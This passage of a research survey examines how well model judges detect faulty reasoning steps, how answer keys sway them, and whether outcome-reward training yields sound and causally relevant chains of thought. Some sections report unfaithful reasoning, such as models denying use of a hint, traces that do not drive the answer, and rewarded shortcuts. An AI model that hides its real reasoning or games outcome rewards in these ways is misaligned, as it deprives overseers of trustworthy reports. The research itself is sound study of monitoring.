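The first four types come from the logic questions and the last four from the Wikipedia questions. Groundedness violations made up 46.2% of the errors on the Wikipedia questions in the test set. On the logic questions, overreaching claims and wrong argument readings were the most common, at 34.4% each.

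Three model judges labelled all the traces. Pham and colleagues took the training data from traces on which the judges largely agreed, and the test set of 437 traces (2,044 steps) from those on which the judges disagreed. Two people independently labelled each step in the test set, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa between the first two was 0.82 for whether a step was supported and 0.75 when the type of error was included. That is high for traces the model judges disagreed on, although the labellers could set aside unsuitable traces and see the correct answer to each question.

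### How well model judges find unsupported steps

The judges in the next table received the documents, the whole trace and descriptions of the error types. F1 here is presumably the usual harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported steps that the judge flags). ProcessBench defines F1 differently. The scores are averages over the four datasets.

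| Judge | Finding unsupported steps (F1) | Naming the error type (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on GRACE | 71.2 | 61.2 |

Between 29% and 49% of the steps in each dataset are unsupported, so a judge that flagged every step would have perfect recall and an average F1 of about 55. Qwen3-8B without special training scored below that. Training on the training set's 6,915 traces brought its score close to those of models several times its size, even though model judges, not people, labeled those traces.

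Telling a judge what kinds of error to look for also helped. Without descriptions of the error types, Gemma-4-31B's score dropped from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7. Showing the judge one step at a time instead of the whole trace lowered Gemma's score by ten points and raised Qwen's by one.

Pham and colleagues built the test set from steps on which three judges disagreed, which probably affects the ranking. When judges disagree about whether a step is supported, at least one must be wrong, so the test set contains many of the judges' own mistakes. Qwen3.5-27B and a Gemma 4 model were among the judges, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were not. The open models might therefore score better on ordinary traces, both in absolute terms and relative to the other two.

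### Right answers after unsupported steps

Of the test traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still end in the right answer (51.6% for the Wikipedia questions and 47.3% for the logic questions). Pham and colleagues describe two ways this can happen.

The first is that a model brings in correct outside knowledge. One question asks for the main international airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answers Stockholm Arlanda, but one of its steps states that the club is in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and that another club is in Malmö. Both statements are true, but neither is in the documents. The label is strict, because one passage mentions the club's "Stockholm rival", which suggests the city. The fault would matter little to someone who only wants to know the airport, but a lawyer who needs an answer based solely on a contract couldn't accept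 a step like this.

The second is that the model corrects itself. In one logic question, a seller says that a used bicycle is in good condition while knowing very little about it. Under the stated principle, this is fraud only if the seller knows the bicycle is defective. Qwen3-8B first writes that the case fits the principle, then notices in the next step that the seller didn't know about the defect, and picks the right option. The unsupported step still counts against the trace, even though the final answer no longer depends on it.

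The 49.5% doesn't estimate how often unsupported steps lead to right answers in general, because the test set contains only traces on which the judges disagreed. Obvious errors are easier to agree on, and they are probably also more likely to lead to a wrong answer. If so, the selection favours subtle or corrected errors and raises the share of right answers. Guessing also produces some right answers, since a model that chooses at random among four options on a logic question is right a quarter of the time, whatever it wrote before.

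The share of traces with an unsupported step that end in the right answer is also easy to confuse with the share of right answers that contain an unsupported step. ProcessBench reports the second share for wrong steps in mathematics. Suppose 40 of 100 traces contain an unsupported step, and 20 of those 40 end in the right answer, as do 54 of the other 60. The first share is then 20 of 40, or 50%, and the second is 20 of 74, or 27%. Someone deciding whether to trust a right answer needs the second share, which requires labeling a random sample of traces.

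## A physics study: checking steps with and without the answer key

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often solutions with right answers contain a false step, using solutions that no judge had pre-selected. Three models attempted 79 hard physics questions, and 24 of the 154 solutions that reached the right answer (16%) contained a false step. The researchers then tested whether model judges check steps better when they have the answer key. The judges scored much higher with the key, but most of the improvement came from comparing the final answer with it, which a judge can do without reading the steps.

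### Labelling the answer and the first false step

The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions. Yeadon and colleagues kept physics questions that need several steps of reasoning, have one exact answer and contain no images. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question in numbered steps, which gave 237 traces.

Each trace has separate labels for whether the final answer is right and for the first step that makes a false claim about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the trace's own earlier steps. Trying an approach and abandoning it isn't an error, but a false claim made along the way is, even if the model later corrects it. A step that merely lacks a justification doesn't count as an error, though it would under Hard2Verify.

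In a pilot, six people labelled the same 18 traces. For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all of them in a structured debate. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

| Label | Agreement between pairs of people (pilot) | Agreement between physicists and models (main study) |
|---|---|---|
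| Final answer right or wrong | 0.930 | 0.956 |
| Whether the trace has a false step | 0.859 | 0.793 |
| Exact first false step | 0.434 | 0.514 |

The last figure in the table covers only traces in which both sides named a step. Picking steps at random would give 0.151. In the pilot, agreement rose to 0.643 when labels one step apart counted as the same. The labellers disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning.

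These figures include agreement by chance. In the final labels, 45% of traces have a false step. If physicists and models had both marked errors at that rate, their agreement of 0.793 would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.58. The pilot also included a coherence rating for each trace, but the researchers dropped it because 92.2% of the ratings had the same value.

In the final labels, 130 traces are clean, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have a right answer but contain a false step. All 83 traces with a wrong answer also contain a false step.

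### Eight judges and three amounts of information

Eight models then judged every trace. They had to decide whether it contained a false step and, if so, name the first one. Each judge did this under three main conditions:

- **No answer.** The judge sees only the question and the trace.
- **Unverified answer.** The judge also sees the reference answer, with a warning that it may be wrong.
- **Certified answer.** The prompt presents the reference answer as known to be correct, and warns that a right final answer can follow a false step.

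The main score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of faulty traces flagged + share of clean traces passed) / 2

A judge that flags either everything or nothing gets 0.5. Unlike ProcessBench's F1, this score doesn't require the judge to name the right step. The table shows results for five of the judges when they didn't have the answer.

| Judge | Faulty traces flagged (%) | Clean traces passed (%) | Balanced accuracy |
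|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2 | 7.8 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6 | 38.0 | 0.528 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6 | 83.7 | 0.632 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9 | 82.2 | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6 | 96.1 | 0.844 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash would come first if only the share of errors caught counted, but it flags nearly every trace.

On average, balanced accuracy was 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the certified one. A program that ignored the steps and flagged every trace whose final answer differed from the key would score higher, at (0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888. It would flag 83 of the 107 faulty traces and pass all 130 clean ones, but it would miss the other 24 faulty traces, which reach the right answer despite a false step.

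### Where the improvement comes from

The published averages imply roughly these flagging rates for the three groups of traces.

| Traces | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (83) | 65% | 95% |
| Right answer, false step (24) | 52% | 44% |
| Clean (130) | 35% | 24% |

All of the gain in catching errors comes from traces with a wrong answer. For the 24 traces with a right answer and a false step, the detection rate changed by −8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0), so it isn't clear that the key made judges worse at finding these errors. About a third of the rise in balanced accuracy comes from fewer false alarms on clean traces, where judges can also reach the right verdict just by comparing the final answer with the key.

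That comparison can't separate faulty traces from clean ones among the 154 with a right answer. Balanced accuracy on these traces rose only slightly, from 0.586 to 0.597.

The answer key also made differences between judges harder to see. Qwen3-32B was close to chance without the key, but with the certified answer it flagged 96.2% of the wrong-answer traces, almost as many as Claude Fable 5 (98.8%).

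In another condition, a judge first gave its verdict without the answer, then saw the certified answer and could revise. On average, judges then flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had passed, but only 18.0% of the passed traces with a right answer and a false step. Some judges also withdrew correct flags. For traces with a right answer and a false step, judges withdrew flags 18.9 percentage points more often than when they reconsidered without seeing the answer.

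Trusting the key is reasonable, because 45% of all traces in this collection contain a false step, compared with 16% of those with a right answer. A judge that only has to decide which traces deserve a closer look should use that information. But using it inflates the judge's score when the goal is to measure how well the judge checks reasoning.

A judge without the answer key can still solve the problem and compare the trace with its own answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested judges that use their own answers as references. They did better when their own answer was right, but could reject correct answers when it was wrong.

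### Swapping the answer key

The three groups of traces differ in more than their final answers, so Yeadon and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the trace the same and changed only the answer presented as certified. They tested seven of the eight judges this way.

In the steel rod example, a model that squares the diameter instead of the radius gets a stress of 11 megapascals instead of 44. This answer doesn't match the true key. If the experimenters replace the key with 11, it matches the faulty trace's answer, but the judge can still find the wrong formula in the trace. They can also give the judge a clean trace that ends in 44, along with a false key of 11.

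| Traces | Change in the key | Change in the share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 82 with a wrong answer | From the true answer to the trace's own wrong answer | −65.9 points |
| The same 82 | From no answer to the trace's own wrong answer | −38.9 points |
| 50 clean | From the true answer to another model's wrong answer | +58.0 points |

A false key that matched the trace was therefore worse than no key. It also made judges pass traces whose errors they had found without a key. In 177 cases, a judge without the key had identified the exact first false step. The judge passed 2 of these traces when given the true key and 98 when given the matching false key.

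Stronger judges also flagged fewer of the wrong-answer traces when given the matching false key. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% without a key and 26.8% with the false one, and Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% and 19.2%.

When a false key contradicted a clean trace, judges often found fault with the trace's reasoning. Of the 199 new flags, 165 named a step before the conclusion. The instructions partly explain this, since a trace with a wrong answer must contain a false step and the prompt asked for the first one. Still, someone reading the judge's report would see a specific criticism of a sound step.

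Judges can also defer to a false reference when they grade answers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. Without a reference solution, the models' average mark differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the available marks. A correct solution cut the error to 8.3%, and a deliberately false one raised it to 31.6%. A correct reference therefore helps in grading answers, even if it adds little to checking steps. The models had instructions to mark strictly by the solution, which probably explains some of their deference to the false one.

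*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found a seemingly opposite problem. When the experimenters replaced the reference answer to a factual question with a false one, judges often ignored it and relied on what they had learned in training. Both results can hold if judges follow a false reference only some of the time. In the marking experiment, models given false solutions took away between 29% and 60% of the marks from answers that deserved full marks, depending on the model, so they did not always follow the false solutions.

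### Naming the right step

Judges named the exact first false step in 26.1% of the 107 faulty traces when they did not see the answer and in 37.9% when they saw the certified answer. If they had flagged the same traces but picked steps at random, they would have been right in about 8% and 11%, respectively.

| Result for a faulty trace | Without the answer (%) | With the certified answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
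| Flag on an earlier step | 14.7 | 11.0 |
| Flag on the right step | 26.1 | 37.9 |
| Flag on a later step | 20.9 | 34.7 |
| Error missed | 38.3 | 16.5 |

The judges missed far fewer errors with the answer key, but many of the additional flags marked a step after the actual error. When a judge did flag a faulty trace, it named the right step about 42% of the time without the key and 45% with it. Judges may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion, which would explain the late flags, but the experiment can't confirm this.

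These scores would probably be higher if the labels were more certain. When physicists and models both named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time, so a judge could not be expected to match the final labels every time. On 19 traces where the physicists, the models and the final label all agreed on the step, judges named it in 38.2% of cases without the answer and 63.2% with it. The answer key therefore seems to help judges locate relatively clear errors.

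*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still struggled to locate the first error in students' solutions even when given a full worked solution. In one example, the student introduces an unknown x and takes six steps, while the worked solution uses a more direct method and takes three, so most of the student's steps have no counterpart in it.

Yeadon and colleagues also showed judges one step at a time, hiding the later steps and the reference answer. This is closer to how a judge would work if it had to stop a model before it finished. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614, and judges named the right step in 19.6% of faulty traces. False alarms add up here because one mistaken flag at any step rejects the whole trace.

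### How serious the 24 errors were

A judge that overlooks a harmless slip may still be useful, so the kind of incorrect step the judges missed matters. Yeadon and colleagues divided the 24 errors in solutions with correct final answers into four classes.

| Class | Example | Traces | Flagged without the answer (%) | Flagged with the certified answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, or made while exploring | The trace gives a matrix the wrong rank and later corrects it | 8 | 45.3 | 35.9 |
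| Side claim | The trace misdescribes a wave's phase when the question asks for its amplitude | 7 | 44.6 | 37.5 |
| Calculation error that doesn't affect the answer | A wrong factor appears twice and cancels out | 7 | 57.1 | 55.4 |
| Error in the main argument | The trace reasons about the wrong quantity | 2 | 87.5 | 56.2 |

Only two of the 24 errors undermined the argument for the answer. One question asked, among other things, whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that it lowers the frequency, but justified this by saying that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The other question asked how many values in a set lie below 14. The model wrongly treated two values, about 11.79 and 11.85, as identical, but its count was still correct because both are below 14.

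Only 2 of the 154 right answers, or 1.3%, rested on an invalid main argument, which weakens the practical case against relying on final answers, at least for these models and questions. The true number could be higher, because the labellers knew the reference answers and may have looked less closely at traces that reached them. The lead author also had to settle the labels of 16 of the 24 traces, so it is debatable whether some of them contain an error.

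The judges' low scores on the 24 traces are therefore weak evidence of how well they detect serious errors. Without the certified answer, they flagged the two errors in the main argument more often than the others. Having the answer made them flag those two less often, but two traces are too few to support a conclusion about either result.

The objection doesn't apply to the main result of the swap experiment, which used traces with wrong answers. Judges passed many of these failed traces when the key matched their conclusion. A judge would face the same problem with a model that deliberately reached an acceptable answer by an unacceptable method, but the errors in this study were ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't show how often judges would miss such a case.

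### Defective reference answers

False answer keys also occur outside experiments. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. Fourteen of those 16 questions remained in the study, with corrected answers.

Those 14 questions account for 42 of the 237 traces. With the original keys, a trace with a correct answer could look wrong, and a model that reproduced the faulty reference answer would get credit. The swap experiment showed that a judge with the same key would tend to confirm both mistakes. The faulty keys in τ-bench caused similar problems for agents, but there a program graded the answers and did not wrongly criticize particular steps.

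Some questions have more than one defensible answer. The researchers dropped one about metal fatigue that required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer used 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a model could reason correctly and still be marked wrong.

Incomplete references are a related problem. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that reference-based labels marked wrong but human annotators judged factually correct. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.291 to 0.339, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780. Among 624 answers, reference-based grading wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. A match was therefore good evidence there that an answer was right, but a mismatch needed an independent check. A match may not be good evidence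 when the key is wrong rather than incomplete, because an answer that matches a wrong key is also wrong.

### A test on PRMBench that found little benefit

In a second experiment, giving judges the answer had almost no effect. The experiment used PRMBench, a test that Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. The errors include redundant steps, circular reasoning, contradictions and missing conditions.

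Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, had four models judge the steps with and without the correct answer, using 200 items for each of PRMBench's three groups of errors. Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and it was tiny. Over all the items, o4-mini located the first error 67% of the time with the answer and 66% without it. The difference was also one percentage point for each of the other three models, one of which did better without the answer.

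In the physics study, by contrast, the certified answer raised the rate of naming the right step by nearly 12 points. The choice of models and the design of PRMBench may each explain some of the difference. PRMBench's inserted errors often leave the final answer unchanged, as a redundant step does by definition. In one published item, six steps apply a formula for the sum of two sines to a problem about their product, yet the solution still ends with the correct value of 1/8. Knowing the answer gives a judge no reason to suspect such a solution, as was also true of the 24 physics traces.

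Also, only 165 of PRMBench's 6,216 items are clean solutions. In the physics study, the answer key helped most in telling faulty traces from clean ones, which adds little to the score on a test where nearly every solution is faulty.

Some of the supplied answers may even have been wrong for the questions the judge was given. Ling and colleagues took each answer from the original solution, but GPT-4o sometimes changed the question when it inserted an error. One original question asks for the values of x for which |x − 3| = 5, and the answer is 8 and −2. The altered version asks when (√(x − 3))² = 5, which rules out −2 because the square root of a negative number isn't real. The altered solution still gives both values. If a judge received the original answer, that answer would match the faulty solution, as in the swap experiment.

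In Ling and colleagues' PRMBench tests, knowing the original answer did little to help the four models find errors that GPT-4o had inserted. This result is too narrow to support their conclusion that errors in reasoning come from the structure of the traces rather than from uncertainty about the answer. With 200 items per comparison, the tests could also have missed moderate effects. For example, on redundant and circular steps, GPT-5.4-nano located the first error in 64% of items with the answer and 57% without it.

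## Training on final answers: whether the steps become sound and whether the answer depends on them

In the physics study, 16% of the solutions with a right answer contained a false step. A common way of training reasoning models would have rewarded all of them in full, because it looks only at the final answer. Researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and a program gives each solution 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. In GRPO, a widely used version, each solution then gets

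advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight solutions are right, those two each have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole solution, so a wrong step on the way to a right answer also becomes more likely.

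*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one of four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams is counterfeit, and the task is to find it in as few weighings as possible. The model's solution weighs the two lightest coins against the two heaviest and draws conclusions from which side sinks, although 3 grams against 8 wouldn't balance even if all the coins were genuine. Its answer of two weighings is right and earns the full reward.

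A rising answer score could therefore come from sounder steps or from better shortcuts. Two studies of this training, one from June 2025 and the other from April 2026, reach conclusions that seem contradictory.

### Counting only solutions with sound steps

Earlier researchers found that trained models do better on one try, but that the untrained base model catches up on pass@k when both get many tries. Some concluded that training only helps the model find solutions faster, not find new ones. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that the base model reaches many of its right answers through faulty steps. With enough tries, even random guessing can often succeed. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about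 64% of the time.

Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, works like pass@k but counts a try as a success only if both the answer and the steps are right. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace. Suppose four of ten solutions have the right answer but only one of those four has sound steps. For five tries drawn from these ten, pass@5 is 97.6% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on final answers, on five sets of mathematics problems. The base model caught up with the trained one on pass@K and sometimes overtook it. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every K up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems were published after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on two easier sets, and there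 was none on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

The weakest part of the study is its judge of the steps, a small model with 8 billion parameters. It checked each solution three times, and the researchers report results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice, or all three times. They also reviewed difficult cases by hand and found that in each case at least one of these three rules gave the right verdict. This is a weak test, because whenever the three checks disagree, the "at least once" and "all three times" rules give opposite verdicts, so one of them must be right. The judge's instructions also count missing steps as errors, which could favour the trained model if it writes its solutions out more fully.

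Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Let p be the share of solutions with sound steps, α the chance that such a solution has the right answer, and β the same chance for a solution with unsound steps. With a large group and a standard deviation of σ, the average advantages are

sound steps: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound steps: −p(α − β) / σ

As long as α is larger than β, training favours sound steps on average. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average advantage is +1.46 for solutions with sound steps and −0.36 for those with unsound steps. But 31% of the rewarded solutions have unsound steps, and each has an advantage of +1.69. A faulty method that reliably gives right answers can therefore become more common. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption may not always hold.

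Their own training run suggests that answers improve faster than steps. After 180 rounds, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but the judge found flawed steps in a substantial fraction of those correct answers.

Ye and colleagues report consistent results. Using Claude to check the reasoning, they found flaws in 26.28% of the right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, and in 8% of those on test problems after GRPO. The two samples may contain different problems, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of training. To reduce the remaining flaws, they ranked the right answers with a process reward model and trained on the better half. This filter removed 65.88% of the flawed answers, whereas dropping half at random would have removed about 50%. The trained model's flaw rate fell from 8% to 6%.

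### Valid steps that play no part in the answer

CoT-Pass@K measures step validity. It can't show step dependence, because a model may write sound steps and get its answer some other way.

Suppose two models are asked how many days January, February and March have in a leap year. Both write "January and February have 31 + 29 = 60 days. With March, that makes 60 + 31 = 91", and both answer 91. One model gets its answer by adding the numbers, while the other memorized 91 from its training data and would give that answer whatever it had written. Researchers have four main tests for distinguishing such cases.

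| Test | Model that remembers 91 | Model that adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace after the first sentence and ask for the answer | 91 | often another number |
| Change the first sentence to "31 + 28 = 59" and let the model continue | 91 | 90 |
| Reword the steps | 91 | 91 |
| Have another model work from the steps, without the final 91 | 91 | 91 |

Only the first two tests separate the models. Rewording instead tests whether a model's exact choice of words carries useful hidden information. The last test checks whether the text is enough to reach the answer, and both models wrote the same text.

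The first two tests can also mislead. A model that adds might finish the sum without writing it out after its steps are cut short, or correct the inserted error by using 29 days for February. In either case its answer would stay at 91, the same result as for the model that remembers the answer.

### Results from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the first three tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace after every sentence and recorded how often the answer differed from the answer given after the full trace. For the second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there. The table gives the results for four of the sets. The first two columns of figures are averages over all the places where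 the researchers cut or altered the trace, and 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Change after cutting | Change after an error | Accuracy without steps (%) | Accuracy with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

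The model relied on its steps for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without them. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so dependence on the steps doesn't mean they help. The figures for inserted errors are probably a little low, because up to a fifth of the rewritten sentences may not have contained a plausible mistake.

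Rewording the steps made almost no difference to accuracy, and replacing them with rows of dots gave no improvement over answering directly, so the benefit of the steps seems to have come from their content. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could answer more of the questions directly.

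A trace can also leave out something that the answer depends on. Lanham and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues put examples in the prompt that favoured a particular answer. The model gave that answer but justified it with other reasons. The four tests could easily miss this, because the answer may still depend on the written steps even when the examples determine those steps. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that later work found the same problem in reasoning models, some of which denied seeing a hint they had used.

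### Recent reasoning models and a flaw in the error test

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for when a model settles on its answer. They tested nine open models, including three trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, on seven benchmarks. After each written step, they read the probability of the right answer from the model's internal activations and counted the model as settled if that probability exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the trace had already stated that answer. The activations and the written trace agreed on only 61.9% of steps on average.

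In 58% of the recorded mismatches, the trace went on while the internal reading hardly changed. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially the same. Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning didn't consistently increase agreement between the trace and the internal reading. Agreement rose from 50.1% to 55.7% in the 14B model, fell from 66.3% to 55.7% in the 32B model and barely changed in the 7B model. The method tracks only the right answer, so it can't detect when a model settles on a wrong one.

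In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found that fewer than 5% of answers were settled early while the model was writing. The two results are compatible if models often work out the answer partway through and then keep writing, but the studies also used different tasks and methods of reading the model.

Garcia also identified a flaw in a common form of the inserted-error test, in which the experimenter alters part of a finished trace and asks the model for the answer. Many traces end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When the altered part included that line, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 percentage points. Without the line, altering the same part of the reasoning lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the test had mostly measured whether the model copied the stated answer. Larger models were less prone to copying. Given correct steps followed by a wrong answer line, several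 7B models nearly always failed, while Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong line about 1% of the time. Lanham and colleagues largely avoided the problem by having the model rewrite everything after the error.

Other researchers have refined the cutting test. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deletes one step at a time to test whether that step is necessary. This can underestimate how much the answer depends on the steps, because if two steps state the same result, deleting either one changes nothing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) excludes questions that the model already answers correctly without reasoning. That removes cases like the remembered 91, so its results can't show how common such cases are.

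### Whether training makes the answer depend on the steps

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned two of the four tests into scores and followed them through training. The first, causal importance, cuts the trace after each of its T tokens:

causal importance = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k tokens of the trace, p_T is the same probability after the whole trace, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two. The score is 0 if cutting the trace short never changes the probability.

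The second score, sufficiency, uses another model, GPT-4o-mini, which receives the trace with the answer removed, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 40 tasks such as rotating a matrix, solving small sudokus and sorting words. In the main experiment, which used Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one puzzle, the Llama model's trace shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

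Both scores have weaknesses. If a model becomes certain of its answer after the first tenth of its trace, the causal importance score is at most about 0.1, even though the model couldn't have answered without that tenth. Of the 40 tasks, 18 ended below 0.1. Sufficiency can be too low for a sound trace that refers to "the second row" without copying it, although a human reader would have the question at hand. It can also be too high if the trace repeats the question, because GPT-4o-mini can then solve the problem itself. The researchers added a stricter version that removes such repetition.

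A second round of training, in which the same model was trained to answer directly without writing steps, gives stronger evidence that many traces were unnecessary. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote steps finished about 5 points behind the one that didn't, but on the other tasks it finished 18 points ahead.

The two studies mostly measure different things. Wen and colleagues asked whether the steps were valid, while Yu and colleagues asked whether the answer depended on them (causal importance) and whether another model could follow them (sufficiency). The studies also used very different tasks, but their results agree where the tasks are most alike. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

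The mathematical argument that training on final answers favours sound steps assumes that such steps make a right answer more likely. This may not hold for the puzzles, which would explain why training didn't improve the steps there. If a model can learn to rotate a matrix without writing anything useful, α and β are nearly equal and the reward barely favours sound steps. So a rising answer score is better evidence of improved reasoning on problems that the model can't solve without writing out the steps.

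Developers can also train for these properties directly. On eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first showed the model 64 worked solutions from o3-mini per task. After the usual training, causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65, and accuracy was higher too. Adding either score to the reward raised both scores and left accuracy about the same. But a score is weaker evidence once it is part of the reward, because the model may learn to raise it without gaining the property it measures.

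### Looking for faulty steps inside the model

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to detect wrong steps from the computation that produced them. The method, first published in October 2025, needs full access to the model, here Llama 3.1 8B:

1. The researchers replace part of each layer with a transcoder, a substitute trained to give nearly the same output using a small number of active features that people can often interpret.
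2. For each written step, they map which features influenced the output and how strongly.
3. They summarise the map in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.
4. A classifier learns from labelled steps which of these patterns go with errors.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows how each classifier did on true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and the school math problems in GSM8K.

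| Classifier trained on | Tested on true-or-false | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best other method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The method beat the alternatives on every task it was trained on, but it transferred poorly. In six tests on an unfamiliar task, it beat the best other method only once and did worse than guessing twice. Training on all three tasks largely solved the problem for those three, but a developer would still need labelled errors for each new kind of task.

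Even on arithmetic, the classifier would produce many false alarms in practice. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and to catch 95% of those, the classifier had to flag 37% of the correct steps. Out of 10,000 steps, it would flag about 114 wrong ones and 3,660 correct ones. The researchers consider the method too expensive for routine checking and present it as a way to study errors.

The labels add some uncertainty, especially for GSM8K, where they came from a model judge alone. On a sample from the other two tasks, Cohen's kappa was only 0.26 between that judge and people, and 0.42 between people. Wrong steps are rare in this data, which lowers kappa, and most disagreements were about steps after the first error, which the researchers then removed.

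In one case, they used the map to correct a mistake. The model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105. The map showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and let the model continue from the same point, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

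## Human ratings compared with automatic scores

Automatic graders trained on human labels are likely to repeat mistakes that the raters consistently make. The reliability of the labels depends on what the raters had to do and how much time they had.

### Preferences, criteria and steps

In a preference rating, a person uses whatever standards they think are important to pick the better of two answers to a request or give each an overall score. In a criterion rating, the person checks an answer against a stated requirement, such as factual accuracy. In a step rating, the person follows the reasoning and marks each step or finds the first wrong one.

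Overall scores are cheaper to collect than error checks. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to score two answers and £0.60 to check two answers for a list of errors. The median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies at most about 1.4 minutes per pair for scoring and 2.8 minutes for checking.

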